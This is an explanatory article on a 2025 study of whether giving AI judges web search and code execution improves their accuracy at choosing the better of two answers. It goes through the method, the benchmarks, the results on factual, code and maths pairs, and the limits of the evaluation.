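# Can web search and code execution make AI judges more accurate? The 2025 study by Arduin Findeis and Apple researchers

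## The task: choosing the better of two answers when both are hard to check

People who build language models regularly have to decide which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Asking human readers is slow and expensive, so they often ask another language model, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM means large language model). The judge normally has only the text and what it learned in training, so it can only spot a wrong date or a faulty program by reading the answer. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge picks the better answer more often when it can search the web and run code. The tools helped greatly with hard programming problems and by varying amounts with long factual answers. Results on maths were mixed, and on some easy tasks the tools made the judge worse.

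Arduin Findeis was a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge and did the work during an internship at Apple. The other five authors, Floris Weers, Guoli Yin, Ke Ye, Ruoming Pang and Tom Gunter, worked at Apple. The paper appeared in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna. A revised version is chapter 4 of Findeis's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, submitted in November 2025 and published by Cambridge in August 2026. According to the thesis, Findeis conceived the project with Weers and Gunter, and developed the method and most of the software with their feedback and additions. Findeis collected the data with Ye, ran the experiments with Weers and Gunter, and wrote the first draft.

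### Pairwise preferences

A pairwise preference consists of a prompt, two answers, and a verdict on which answer is better. The verdict can come from a person or from an AI judge, which the paper calls an "AI annotator". Nobody has to define a good answer in advance or score each answer. That makes the format attractive for tasks such as drafting an email, where no program can compare the result with a reference solution.

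These verdicts can be used to rank models. On the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, and the site turns the votes into a leaderboard. Findeis compares this to a blind taste test. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval use an AI judge instead of human voters, which costs far less.

The other use is training. Developers commonly fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score, to a large set of preferences, and then train a language model to produce answers that score well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

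$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Each answer's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded verdicts, including the wrong ones, as probable as possible. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

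On a leaderboard, annotators' random mistakes largely average out over thousands of votes, but a consistent bias shifts the ranking. A consistent bias does more harm in training, because the language model learns from it. If annotators tend to pick the more confident answer, confident answers score higher and the model learns to sound more confident.

### Why some pairs are hard to judge

Comparing two answers is usually easier than grading one. Findeis and colleagues built their tools for three kinds of task where even the comparison is difficult: long factual answers, advanced code, and maths.

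A pair from their factual test set shows the problem. Both answers describe the Leaning Tower of Pisa in two fluent paragraphs full of dates, heights and names of architects. The worse answer gives the tower nine storeys rather than the other's eight, and includes "possibly sabotage" among the causes of the lean. A reader who doesn't know the building would have to look up a dozen claims to be sure which answer is better. Most readers will judge by the writing instead.

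In maths, an even smaller detail can decide which answer is correct. In one of the paper's examples, a lemon tree costs 90 dollars to plant and brings in 7.50 dollars a year after expenses, and the question is how many years pass before the owner starts earning money. Both answers divide 90 by 7.5 and get 12, but only the one labelled correct then adds a year, because after twelve years the owner has only broken even. Code is hard to check because a program can look tidy and still fail on an input nobody has tried, and an annotator who does not understand the syntax can judge little except style.

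Human annotators could check these answers with enough expertise and time, but they often lack both. AI judges don't get tired, but they make up facts and make arithmetic mistakes. Checking correctness also won't always show which answer is better. Findeis and colleagues point out that an annotator who looks only for errors may miss the readability that separates an excellent answer from a merely correct one.

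### Known biases of people and judges

In 2025 Findeis wrote a blog post, "Common issues with (human) ranking feedback", and later worked it into chapter 2 of the thesis. Some of the problems it describes concern the choice of prompts and models. For example, in a public release of 100,000 LMArena comparisons, one Claude model appears in about 7% of pairs and a Mistral model in about 0.8%. Other problems concern the verdicts. In the same release, 38.4% of votes are ties. In the AlpacaEval data, human annotators agreed with one another only 65.7% of the time, which is a reason for caution when treating human verdicts as the truth that a judge must match. Some of that disagreement presumably reflects differences in taste, and some reflects bias.

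The best-documented bias among human annotators is towards assertive writing. *Human feedback is not gold standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that human preference scores give too little weight to factuality. *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* (Hosking, 2024) says that both the assertiveness and the complexity of an answer skew human annotations. This is a particular problem for long factual answers, because annotators are supposed to catch confident mistakes.

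A common complaint used to be that both people and AI judges tended to pick the longer answer. Current judges seem to do this much less. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions with human verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below about 0.01 for every judge, including GPT-4o, one of the models in Findeis's study. Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions, so the preference for longer answers might return with a different prompt.

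The order of the answers still affects some judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The deviation was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.045 for GPT-4o, and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a fairly low deviation of 0.041. Yet in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, swapping the order changed the same model's verdict in 908 cases, and in 794 of these it picked whichever summary came second both times. So a judge with little position bias on one kind of material may have a lot on another. Findeis and colleagues shuffled the order within their pairs, which stops such a bias from systematically favouring the right or wrong answers, but a judge that always picks the second answer will still be right only half the time.

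Judges' bias toward certain styles has been harder to correct than their bias toward length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style-bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, and warns that the bias could disadvantage models trained on text with less markdown formatting.

Researchers disagree most about self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own output. It is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent "gold" score for each answer from the judge's score. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) counts a judge as biased only if it picks its own wrong answers more often than equally wrong answers from a similarly capable model. Without this comparison, the measurement may reflect ordinary confusion about hard questions.

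Studies with such controls disagree. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when the judge was not told who had produced an answer, and that merely labelling an answer as the judge's own raised its score. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted on programming problems and was stronger where the judge recognised the output as its own. Familiarity may partly explain the bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that the judge can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Findeis and colleagues define the bias similarly, as a preference for answers that are probable under the judge's own model. The difference between favouring one's own answers and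 favouring predictable ones matters for their code test, in which GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers and other GPT models judged them.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

To score a judge, Findeis and colleagues took pairs of answers in which the better one was known and counted how often the judge picked it. They call this share "agreement", which is the same as accuracy on a two-way choice. Guessing gives about 50%. The measure makes sense only if the labels are reliable, so they mostly used pairs on which experts agree and avoided contentious subjects such as politics.

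Other researchers prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. The 2025 paper mentions kappa briefly in a footnote. In the thesis Findeis extends that footnote, noting that random ordering of the pairs fixes $p_e$ at 0.5, so that

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - 0.5}{0.5}$$

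An agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6, meaning the judge is 60% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Agreement below 50% gives a negative kappa. The conversion is linear, so the study's judges would rank in the same order by kappa as by agreement. Findeis used agreement because it is easier to read and is the usual measure on RewardBench, the study's main existing benchmark.

Norman and colleagues report both agreement and kappa, so the formula can be roughly checked. On RewardBench, with the order randomised, GPT-4o's agreement was 88.3%. The formula gives a kappa of 0.77, close to the 0.745 they calculated. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's agreement was 83.2%, for which the formula gives 0.66, well above the reported 0.451. Much of this gap probably comes from ties, which MT-Bench allows and their agreement figure leaves out. The formula is safe to use for Findeis's forced choices between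 two shuffled answers, but it should be checked before being applied to other benchmarks.

### The baseline judges

To measure how much tools help, Findeis and colleagues used four baseline judges without tools. Two used the same simple method, called pick-best, in which the model gets a short prompt to select the better text. One ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already old and weak by 2025, and the other on GPT-4o. The third was the AlpacaEval 2.0 judge, which runs on GPT-4-Turbo and bases its verdict on the probabilities the model assigns to the possible replies. The fourth was the ArenaHard judge on GPT-4o, which has much longer instructions and requires the model to write its own answer to the prompt before comparing the two it was given.

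The pick-best judge on GPT-4o and the ArenaHard judge use the same model and differ only in the prompt and in how the software reads the verdict. Comparing them shows how much a better prompt can help without tools. This control is important because a judge with tools also uses new prompts, which could explain part of its gain over a bare question. The researchers were a little surprised that the pick-best judge on GPT-4o held up well on many of their datasets.

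Findeis and colleagues described the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard judges as arguably state of the art, which was reasonable then but no longer is. In tests that Norman and colleagues ran in March and April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.6% on RewardBench and GPT-4o scored 88.3%. The difference was far larger on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labelled for objective correctness, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and GPT-4o 66.7%. A tool that corrects GPT-4o's errors may not help a judge that would not have made them.

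### RewardBench and its ceiling

RewardBench is a public collection of prompts, each with one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer. Its makers designed it for reward models, but it works equally well for testing judges. The version that Norman and colleagues ran has 2,981 pairs covering ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety (where the right answer is often a refusal), maths and code. The pairs include material from older tests such as AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and LLMBar. Findeis and colleagues chose RewardBench for this breadth.

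Its code and maths questions were too easy to show whether tools help a judge. The code subsets come from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and each has 164 pairs of answers. A simple GPT-4o judge already scored above 97% on every code subset, so it got at most five pairs wrong in each. It scored over 90% on the maths pairs, with fewer than 45 wrong. A perfect code checker could have raised the code scores by at most three points, and a few chance errors would hide a gain of that size.

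High scores on the maths pairs may also overstate what a judge can do. In these pairs, correct solutions consistently have fewer steps than incorrect ones, so a judge could do well by picking the shorter solution without following the argument. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) argues that RewardBench is no longer relevant to the best reward models because the benchmark contains artifacts and top scores exceed 95%.

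Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, in June 2025, a month before the ACL meeting. Most of its prompts have one right answer among four, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. Findeis and colleagues had by then instead made new, harder pairs for factual answers, code and maths, and used RewardBench mainly to check that the tools did not reduce accuracy on other tasks.

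## Building a judge that can search the web and run code

Findeis and colleagues call their judge with tools the Evaluation Agent. It works in a fixed order, starting with a domain check, in which a language model reads each answer and replies to a few questions to determine which tools to run. The selected tools then examine the answers. Finally, the model reads both answers together with the tools' results and picks the better one. If no tool suits either answer, the software instead returns the verdict of an ordinary baseline judge.

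The procedure relies on structured output, which means the model has to reply in a machine-readable format with named fields, such as a "truthful" field that can only be true or false. This reduces the number of replies that the software can't read. Each field also has a short description, which works as part of the prompt.

### The domain check

The model sees one answer at a time, with the prompt that produced it. For the code tool, it answers one yes-or-no question about whether the text "might benefit from running code". For the maths checker, it also answers one question, about whether the text involves maths or arithmetic that may benefit from careful checking.

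For the fact-checking tool, the model answers five questions. It reports whether the text contains facts that a web search could check, whether it could come from a wiki page, whether it is a solution to a maths problem, and whether it gives a word count. It also rates from 0 to 5 how confident it is that a search will help to pick the better answer. The questions about maths and word counts presumably keep the tool from being used on texts that look factual but can't be confirmed online.

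The software then applies a simple rule to the replies to decide whether to run each tool. Several tools can run on the same answer, but each runs only once.

Because the model assesses the two answers separately, a tool may suit one but not the other. When that happens, the software in effect chooses at random, with equal odds, between returning the baseline judge's verdict and using the tools. This is crude, since using the tools produces evidence about only one answer.

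Any judge can serve as the fallback. In their experiments, Findeis and colleagues swapped only this baseline judge and reused the same runs of the domain check, the tools and the final decision, because the steps with tools took most of the computing. The choice of fallback hardly affects the verdict on tasks where the tools nearly always run.

### Checking facts with web searches

The fact-checking tool adapts the Search Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024 for checking the facts in a single long text. The model first splits the answer into separate facts, leaving out any that a web search could not verify. Because a fact taken out of its paragraph often makes no sense by itself ("It was completed in 1372"), the model then rewrites each one to be self-contained, using the original question and the rest of the answer.

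The model then chooses how many web searches to run for each fact, up to three by default. It reads the results, writes a justification of at most three sentences, and marks the fact true or false.

SAFE also checks whether each fact is relevant to the question. Findeis and colleagues dropped that step because they wanted every false statement to be visible when the model compares two answers, even one about a side issue. The model can then weigh each error's importance in its final decision.

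The weak point is the marking step, where a language model alone decides what the search results show and nothing checks its decision. The model also has to choose between true and false, even if the searches find nothing useful. In that case it will probably mark a true but obscure fact as false, because the prompt asks whether the search results support the statement.

In the thesis, Findeis adds that fact-checking may have a higher error rate than the other tools because it needs so many of these judgements. If the model marks 95% of facts correctly and its mistakes are independent, the chance of it marking 20 facts without a mistake is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

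The tool passes on only a list of the rewritten facts, each with a green tick or a red cross. The model makes its final decision without the search results or the justifications, so it can't distinguish a clear refutation from a search that found nothing.

### Running code and checking maths

To check programs, the tool uses OpenAI's code interpreter, which lets a model write and run Python. Findeis and colleagues instruct the model to treat the answer as a student's work, think of unit tests, run them, and report only whether the solution is correct. Unit tests are short checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected one. The model may run code several times, but the tool passes on only its last conclusion.

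The model writes its own tests, so the tool works on ordinary preference data, which rarely include tests. Themis, an earlier system that gives similar tools to a reward model, needs someone to supply the tests. However, a model that writes its own tests may write one that is wrong, or one so easy that a faulty program passes it.

The maths checker uses the same interpreter, but the model is instructed to act as a maths tutor and must write and run code to validate the answer. The researchers made this a separate tool after the general code tool transferred poorly to maths in early trials. Running code protects against arithmetic errors, but it doesn't help a model that has misread the question. In the lemon tree problem, for instance, the arithmetic is right in both answers, so running code will reveal the wrong one only if the model first realises that a year is missing.

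Anyone rebuilding these tools today will probably have to replace the connection to OpenAI. For their test of GPT-4o with tools, the researchers cite the Assistants API documentation. OpenAI's *Assistants API tools* lists the code interpreter as one of that API's tools. OpenAI closed the API on 26 August 2026 and now directs developers to its Responses API, according to its *Assistants migration guide*.

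### The final decision

The model now receives the original prompt, both answers, and the tool output for each. It writes a short justification and then must choose the better answer, with no ties allowed.

No formula converts the ticks and crosses into a score. The model's only instructions are to choose an answer based on the information provided and to take the tool output into account. It can therefore consider qualities that the tools don't measure, such as readability. It may reasonably prefer a much clearer answer despite a small error, but it can also ignore good evidence.

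### The Leaning Tower of Pisa as an example

The two answers about the Leaning Tower of Pisa can illustrate the steps. The walkthrough below is inferred from the published prompts, not taken from an actual run.

Both answers look like encyclopaedia entries, so the domain check should select fact-checking for each. Neither contains code, so the code checker should stay off. The maths checker should stay off too, although the model might misclassify the heights and dates as arithmetic.

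The model then splits the answers into facts. The worse answer includes the sentence "The final design included nine stories, including the chamber for the bells". The model makes this self-contained by rewriting it as something like "The final design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa had nine storeys, including the bell chamber." The matching fact from the better answer is that the tower had eight storeys. Both answers count the bell chamber, so they contradict each other. If the model leaves out that the count includes the bell chamber, a website that counts seven storeys plus a belfry could seem to refute both.

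If the searches go well, the model will mark nine storeys as wrong and eight as right. The worse answer also says that "possibly sabotage" caused the lean, which is harder to check. Few websites will explicitly deny this, so the model would have to draw a conclusion from finding nothing.

The better answer may also get crosses, because the researchers planted errors in one answer of each pair and corrected only the obvious errors in the other. For example, a search might contradict the better answer's claim that the last bell was installed in 1377.

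The model makes its final decision by comparing two long lists, mostly of ticks. It has to pick out the cross beside "nine storeys" and judge how much it matters.

### Why the procedure is fixed

The model has little freedom in this process. It influences which tools run and how many searches to make, but it can't go back to a tool after seeing a surprising result. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that follow a prescribed sequence, judges that plan after reading the input, and judges that revise their checks as results come in. The judge with tools makes a small plan during the domain check, then follows a set sequence. In the survey, even fixed retrieval or testing procedures can count as agentic judging.

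Findeis and colleagues' early prototypes gave the model less guidance, especially about when to use a tool, and were too unreliable to be of much practical use.

They also tested GPT-4o with a code interpreter and web search but without the procedure. They used the prompts of the pick-best and ArenaHard judges on the three target tasks and on RewardBench pairs outside those tasks. On every set of pairs, GPT-4o did about as well with the tools as without them, or worse. With the tools and the ArenaHard prompt, it often didn't follow the required reply format, so the software could not extract a verdict. This happened most often on the long factual answers and the RewardBench pairs.

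So access to tools was not enough for GPT-4o. The test removed the domain check, the tool instructions and the final prompt all at once, so it can't show which part of the procedure makes the difference. The unreadable replies may occur simply because the ArenaHard judge extracts its verdict from free text, whereas the full procedure uses structured output. The researchers think more work on the prompt might reduce the problem.

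A model with suitable training may need less guidance. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained small judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to decide for themselves when to write and run code. During training, each verdict earned the reward

$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{I}[R_t = 1 \wedge R_f = 1]\right)$$

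Here $R_c$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. $R_t$ is 1 if any code runs without errors and the judge makes no more than three tool calls. $R_f$ is 1 if the reply has the correct format. The term in square brackets is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

For safety and general helpfulness prompts, Xu and colleagues added a rule that $R_f$ is 1 only if the judge uses no tool. A correct verdict on a safety prompt gets a reward of 1 without tools but only 0.1 with them. The judge thus learns during training much of what the domain check is meant to decide. These judges beat strong reasoning judges without tools by up to 7.7% on pairwise comparisons. They could run code but not search the web, so the result is little evidence of whether a judge could manage its own fact-checking.

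### Where the domain check goes wrong

The domain check rarely misses a task the tools were built for. The judge fell back to its baseline on 0.2% of the hard code pairs, 0.3% of the maths pairs and 2.2% of the long factual pairs.

The judge is worse at keeping the tools away from other tasks. On the RewardBench pairs outside the target tasks, which cover chat and safety, it fell back to judging without tools 73.9% of the time. It used the tools on the rest, roughly 400 of 1,554 pairs. Not all of these uses were mistakes, since a chat answer can contain facts worth checking, but most versions of the judge lost a little accuracy across the 1,554 pairs.

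To see why, Findeis and colleagues read 30 pairs on which the tools had run and the judge had picked the wrong answer in at least one run. In 9 of them the judge had used an unsuitable tool. In 18 the baseline judge was wrong as well. Six pairs had both problems: the judge used an unsuitable tool on a safety prompt, but the baseline judge did no better. If the 9 include these 6, as the paper's wording suggests, the 30 pairs divide like this:

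| | Baseline judge also wrong | Baseline judge right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsuitable tool | 6 | 3 |
| No unsuitable tool | 12 | 9 |

On this reading, the tools turned a right verdict into a wrong one in 12 of the 30 pairs, and only 3 of those involved an unsuitable tool, so a stricter domain check would have corrected few of the verdicts. The researchers describe the remaining failures only as more varied. Because they chose only pairs that the judge got wrong, the sample can't show how often the tools corrected a baseline judge's mistake.

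The safety failures are the easiest to explain. Suppose one answer fulfils a dangerous request and the other refuses. The refusal is the right choice, but the domain check doesn't cover whether the request should be answered at all. The harmful answer may contain many checkable facts, so the judge checks them and prefers the more factually correct answer. A refusal usually contains nothing to check, so the pair may be decided by the coin flip. If the tools do run, the model receives a list of passed checks for the harmful answer and nothing for the refusal.

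### Adding and removing tools

To add a tool, a developer has to write its questions for the domain check, a rule for deciding from the replies whether to use the tool, and the code that runs it. The maths checker is the simplest example to copy because it has one question, runs if the reply is yes, and sends the answer to the code interpreter.

Findeis and colleagues advise developers to give each tool a narrow domain and run it only on tasks where it is very likely to help. Otherwise each new tool may reduce accuracy on tasks it wasn't meant for. Their own questions are looser than this, since many texts "might benefit" from running code.

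As a next step, Findeis and his colleagues propose a safety tool that would detect potentially harmful requests and signal that a refusal is probably the better answer. It would use either a small classifier or an extra prompt to a language model. Nearly half of the RewardBench pairs outside the target tasks (740 of 1,554) come from safety datasets. A safety tool might also help with the 6 pairs where the judge used an unsuitable tool and the baseline judge was wrong too, since switching off the unsuitable tool would not have fixed those.

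In the thesis, Findeis also suggests removing a tool if developers already know it doesn't help with their kind of data. A team that only compares answers to dangerous requests, for example, could switch off fact-checking altogether rather than rely on the domain check to do so.

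## Testing the judge on long factual answers, code and maths

Findeis and colleagues tested the judge with tools on three sets of pairs that they made themselves and on RewardMATH, an existing maths benchmark. These are the main scores they report:

| Task | Pairs | Baseline judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Long factual answers | 100 | Pick-best, GPT-4o | 63% | 81% |
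| Long factual answers | 100 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o | 78% | 80% |
| Hard code | 310 | Pick-best, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Hard code | 310 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o | 38% | 72% |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 116 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o | above 56% | about 56% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 483 | Pick-best, GPT-4o | 75.41% | 92.75% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 483 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o | 87.91% | 92.55% |

The GPT-4o judges with tools are nearly identical on any one task, because they share the same tool runs and rarely fall back to their baselines. On RewardMATH, their scores of 92.75% and 92.55% work out to 448 and 447 correct verdicts. How much a judge gains from tools therefore depends mostly on how weak its baseline was. For a developer who already has a good prompt, the ArenaHard rows are the relevant ones.

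### Long factual answers

The prompts come from LongFact, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published with their fact-checking method, SAFE. Findeis and colleagues drew 100 prompts at random from the part of LongFact that asks about particular objects. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each, aiming for five sentences on 80 of the prompts and eight on the other 20. The researchers then inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong number, name or date, by hand into one answer of each pair and tried not to change its style. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer.

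Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't find the better one by recognising its author. The factual set is therefore better controlled than the code set, but its labels are less certain. GPT-4o-mini makes its own mistakes, and the researchers describe the unedited answer only as "likely" to be more accurate. The planted errors are also the kind that the fact-checking tool handles best, since each is a single false statement that a web page could contradict. The set doesn't test for answers that mislead by leaving something out.

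Every baseline judge improved when it got the tools. On GPT-4o, the pick-best judge gained 18 points, but the ArenaHard judge gained only 2. The ArenaHard judge has a longer prompt, and without tools it was already 15 points ahead of the pick-best judge, so the longer prompt produced most of the improvement that web searches did.

One possible reason is that the ArenaHard judge writes its own answer first. If GPT-4o writes that the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys, an answer with nine will stand out. Findeis and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the longer prompt helps only with facts the model already knows, and web search would help more on obscure subjects.

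#### How much of the gain could be luck

A score on 100 pairs is imprecise. The paper doesn't give a sampling error, but the usual formula for the standard error of a score near 80% gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 points. Another 100 pairs of the same kind could easily move the score by that much in either direction. The error bars in the paper measure something else. Findeis and colleagues ran each judge five times with different random seeds and plotted the standard deviation between runs. That captures how far a judge's verdicts vary on the same pairs, but repeating the test adds no new pairs.

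Even the 4 points may be a little optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual error bars tend to be too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

Since both judges saw the same pairs, it is fairer to compare them only on the pairs where their verdicts differ. The paper doesn't give these counts, but the scores limit what they can be. For the ArenaHard judge, a gain of 2 points means that the tools corrected about two more verdicts than they spoiled. The most favourable case is that they corrected two and spoiled none. Even then, if the tools were equally likely to correct or spoil a verdict, they would correct both with a probability of one in four, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

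The 18-point gain is much less likely to be due to chance. The judge with tools got about 19 pairs wrong, so the tools can have turned at most 19 correct verdicts into wrong ones, in which case they corrected 37 others. Even in this worst case, the gain is about 2.5 standard errors. Web searches almost certainly helped compared with the short prompt, but we can't tell from these 100 pairs whether they helped compared with the long one.

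#### The comparison with human annotators

Three human annotators also judged all 100 pairs. On average they called 18% of the pairs ties, and they picked the answer labelled better in 76.83% of their other verdicts. Findeis and colleagues report that all the tool-using judges built on GPT-4-type baselines did better, and suggest that time limits and fatigue may have lowered the annotators' accuracy. Wei and colleagues had also found that SAFE sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators.

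The comparison is uneven because the judges had to choose and the annotators did not. If a coin flip replaced each tie, the annotators' score would be

$$0.82 \times 76.83\% + 0.18 \times 50\% \approx 72\%$$

This adjustment, which is not in the paper, widens the judges' lead. But the ArenaHard judge scored 78% without tools, so a judge did not need web search to match these annotators.

It is also unclear how much time the annotators had and whether they could look things up. They were not experts, and Findeis says in the thesis that the full details of the process can't be published because the annotation pipeline is proprietary. An annotator who could check every date would be much harder for the AI judge to outperform than one with two minutes and no browser.

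### Hard code

For code, Findeis and colleagues used APPS, a benchmark of programming problems that come with unit tests and, in most cases, a working Python solution. They kept the 310 competition-level problems that had a solution and used that solution as the better answer in each pair. For the worse answer, they had GPT-4 write programs until they had a failing one for every problem.

The tools produced their largest gains here, raising the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge's score by 40 points and the ArenaHard judge's by 34. With 310 pairs, the standard error of a score is below 3 points, so sampling error can't explain gains this large.

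The baseline scores ranged from 26% to 42%, although random guessing would score about 50%. Even 42% is nearly three standard errors below that, so the judges' preference for the wrong programs is unlikely to be chance. Findeis and colleagues point to slight differences in style between the two sources of programs, and suggest self-preference bias as a possible explanation, since GPT models were judging GPT-4's code.

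#### Authorship predicts the label

Every correct program in this set already existed in APPS, and GPT-4 wrote every wrong one. A judge could therefore get a perfect score by spotting GPT-4's style and choosing the other program. The baseline judges did roughly the opposite. If someone took the judge that scored 26% and reversed all its verdicts, it would score 74%, slightly more than the 71% and 72% of the judges with tools, without running a line of code. (The reversal is a thought experiment and not one of the paper's tests.)

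This doesn't mean that the code tool failed. Its instructions don't favour code written by people, and a failed unit test is a good reason to reject a program. But the gain probably has two parts. Running the code helps the judge find faulty programs, and having any test result may also make it rely less on the style that had misled it. An unbiased baseline judge would have scored about 50%, and the ArenaHard judge with tools would have beaten that by 22 points rather than 34.

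Pairs of programs by the same author would separate the two effects. Researchers could sample one model until it had written a passing and a failing program for each problem, or pair human contestants' successful and failed attempts. A more informative test would also include swapped pairs, in which GPT-4's program is right and the human's is wrong. If authorship misleads the baseline judges, they should score below 50% on the original pairs and well above 50% on the swapped ones. A judge that relies on test results should do about equally well on both.

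Another control would be to run the whole procedure but leave the interpreter's conclusion out of the final decision. This would show how much of the gain comes from the new prompts.

#### What the printed example suggests

Findeis and colleagues print one pair from the code set. The task is to find the smallest number that is at least as large as a given number and whose digits repeat every $k$ places. The prompt includes two sample inputs with the expected outputs. In one, $k = 2$ and the input 1234 should give 1313. If the other prompts are similar, the model starts with some reliable tests and doesn't have to invent them all. People who ask a chatbot for code often supply no tests, so the tool may do worse on their questions.

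The pair also gives reason to doubt the labels. GPT-4's program, labelled wrong, copies the first $k$ digits across the whole number. If the result is too small, it adds one to those digits and copies them again. This method is sound, and the program labelled correct uses it too. A hand trace of GPT-4's program, using the clean listing in Findeis's thesis, gives the right output for both samples and shows no fault, even where adding one means carrying past a 9. The program labelled correct would not run as printed, because it has four quotation marks in a row where Python needs two.

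The quotation marks may be an error from exporting the listing, and the programs the judges saw may differ from the printed ones. One example also can't show how common wrong labels are. But Findeis and colleagues describe checking the maths labels by hand and mention no similar check for code, so it would be worth rerunning all 620 programs before anyone reuses the set.

#### A weak model with a strong score

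With tools, the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge scored 71%, only a point below the ArenaHard judge on the much stronger GPT-4o. The researchers do not state which model wrote and ran the tests for this judge. If GPT-3.5-Turbo did, the tools closed nearly the whole gap, but a stronger model may have done that work and left GPT-3.5-Turbo only to read its conclusions. Anyone planning to save money with a small judge should be able to check this in the experiment code that Findeis and colleagues have released.

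The researchers also tried Themis, the earlier reward model with tools, on several of their sets, including the factual, code and GSM8K pairs. It scored between 48.0% and 49.5%, no better than guessing. They suspect either their setup or Themis was at fault. Themis's code tool also needs unit tests, which most of these sets lack. The study therefore has no useful comparison with another judge that uses tools.

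### Maths

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems. To get a hard set, Findeis and colleagues kept the 116 problems that GPT-4o failed to solve and paired each wrong answer with the dataset's solution.

The judges with tools reached only about 56%. They beat some of the baselines, but all of them did worse than the ArenaHard judge, which had no tools. With 116 pairs, the standard error is about 4.6 points by the same formula as before, so 56% is not clearly better than guessing.

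The test was especially hard for judges that run on GPT-4o because it used problems that GPT-4o had already got wrong, and a judge on the same model is likely to misread a question in the same way. By that reasoning, the ArenaHard judge should also have done badly, since it begins by solving the problem itself. Its good result is puzzling, and the researchers conclude only that a more complex method does not always beat a simpler one.

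#### Twelve years or thirteen

In the lemon tree problem, the arithmetic is right in both answers. GPT-4o's answer stops at 12 years, when the tree has paid for itself, and the dataset's solution adds one more. The question is how long it will take "before he starts earning money", which can be read in two ways. If it means the first profitable year, the answer is 13. If it means the number of years before the profit starts, 12 is a reasonable answer, and arguably the more natural one. The maths checker has to choose one of these readings to judge GPT-4o's answer, and calculation can't settle which is right.

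There are probably more such questions in the set. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined 300 GSM8K questions and found 26 badly written and 1 with a wrong label. In one flawed question, a farmer has ten stalls at the start and twenty a sentence later. The share of flawed questions was higher than the error rates reported for leading models on GSM8K. Keeping only the questions that a strong model fails therefore tends to select flawed ones.

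Findeis and colleagues knew of the problems with GSM8K and checked their set. They used public lists of errors to find two wrong labels, then solved the remaining problems by hand and found no others. In both mislabelled pairs, the judges with tools consistently chose GPT-4o's answer, which was correct but was scored as wrong. Correcting the two labels would raise the score of the judges with tools by about 1.7 points, to around 58%, and that of the baseline judges by somewhat less. But checking whether the official answer is right will not remove a question like the lemon tree, where both answers are defensible.

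#### RewardMATH

The tools did much better on RewardMATH. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this benchmark of 483 problems, each with one correct solution and nine wrong ones. Findeis and colleagues paired each correct solution with one of its nine wrong ones, picked at random. With the tools, the pick-best judge on GPT-4o gained about 17 points and the ArenaHard judge gained nearly 5.

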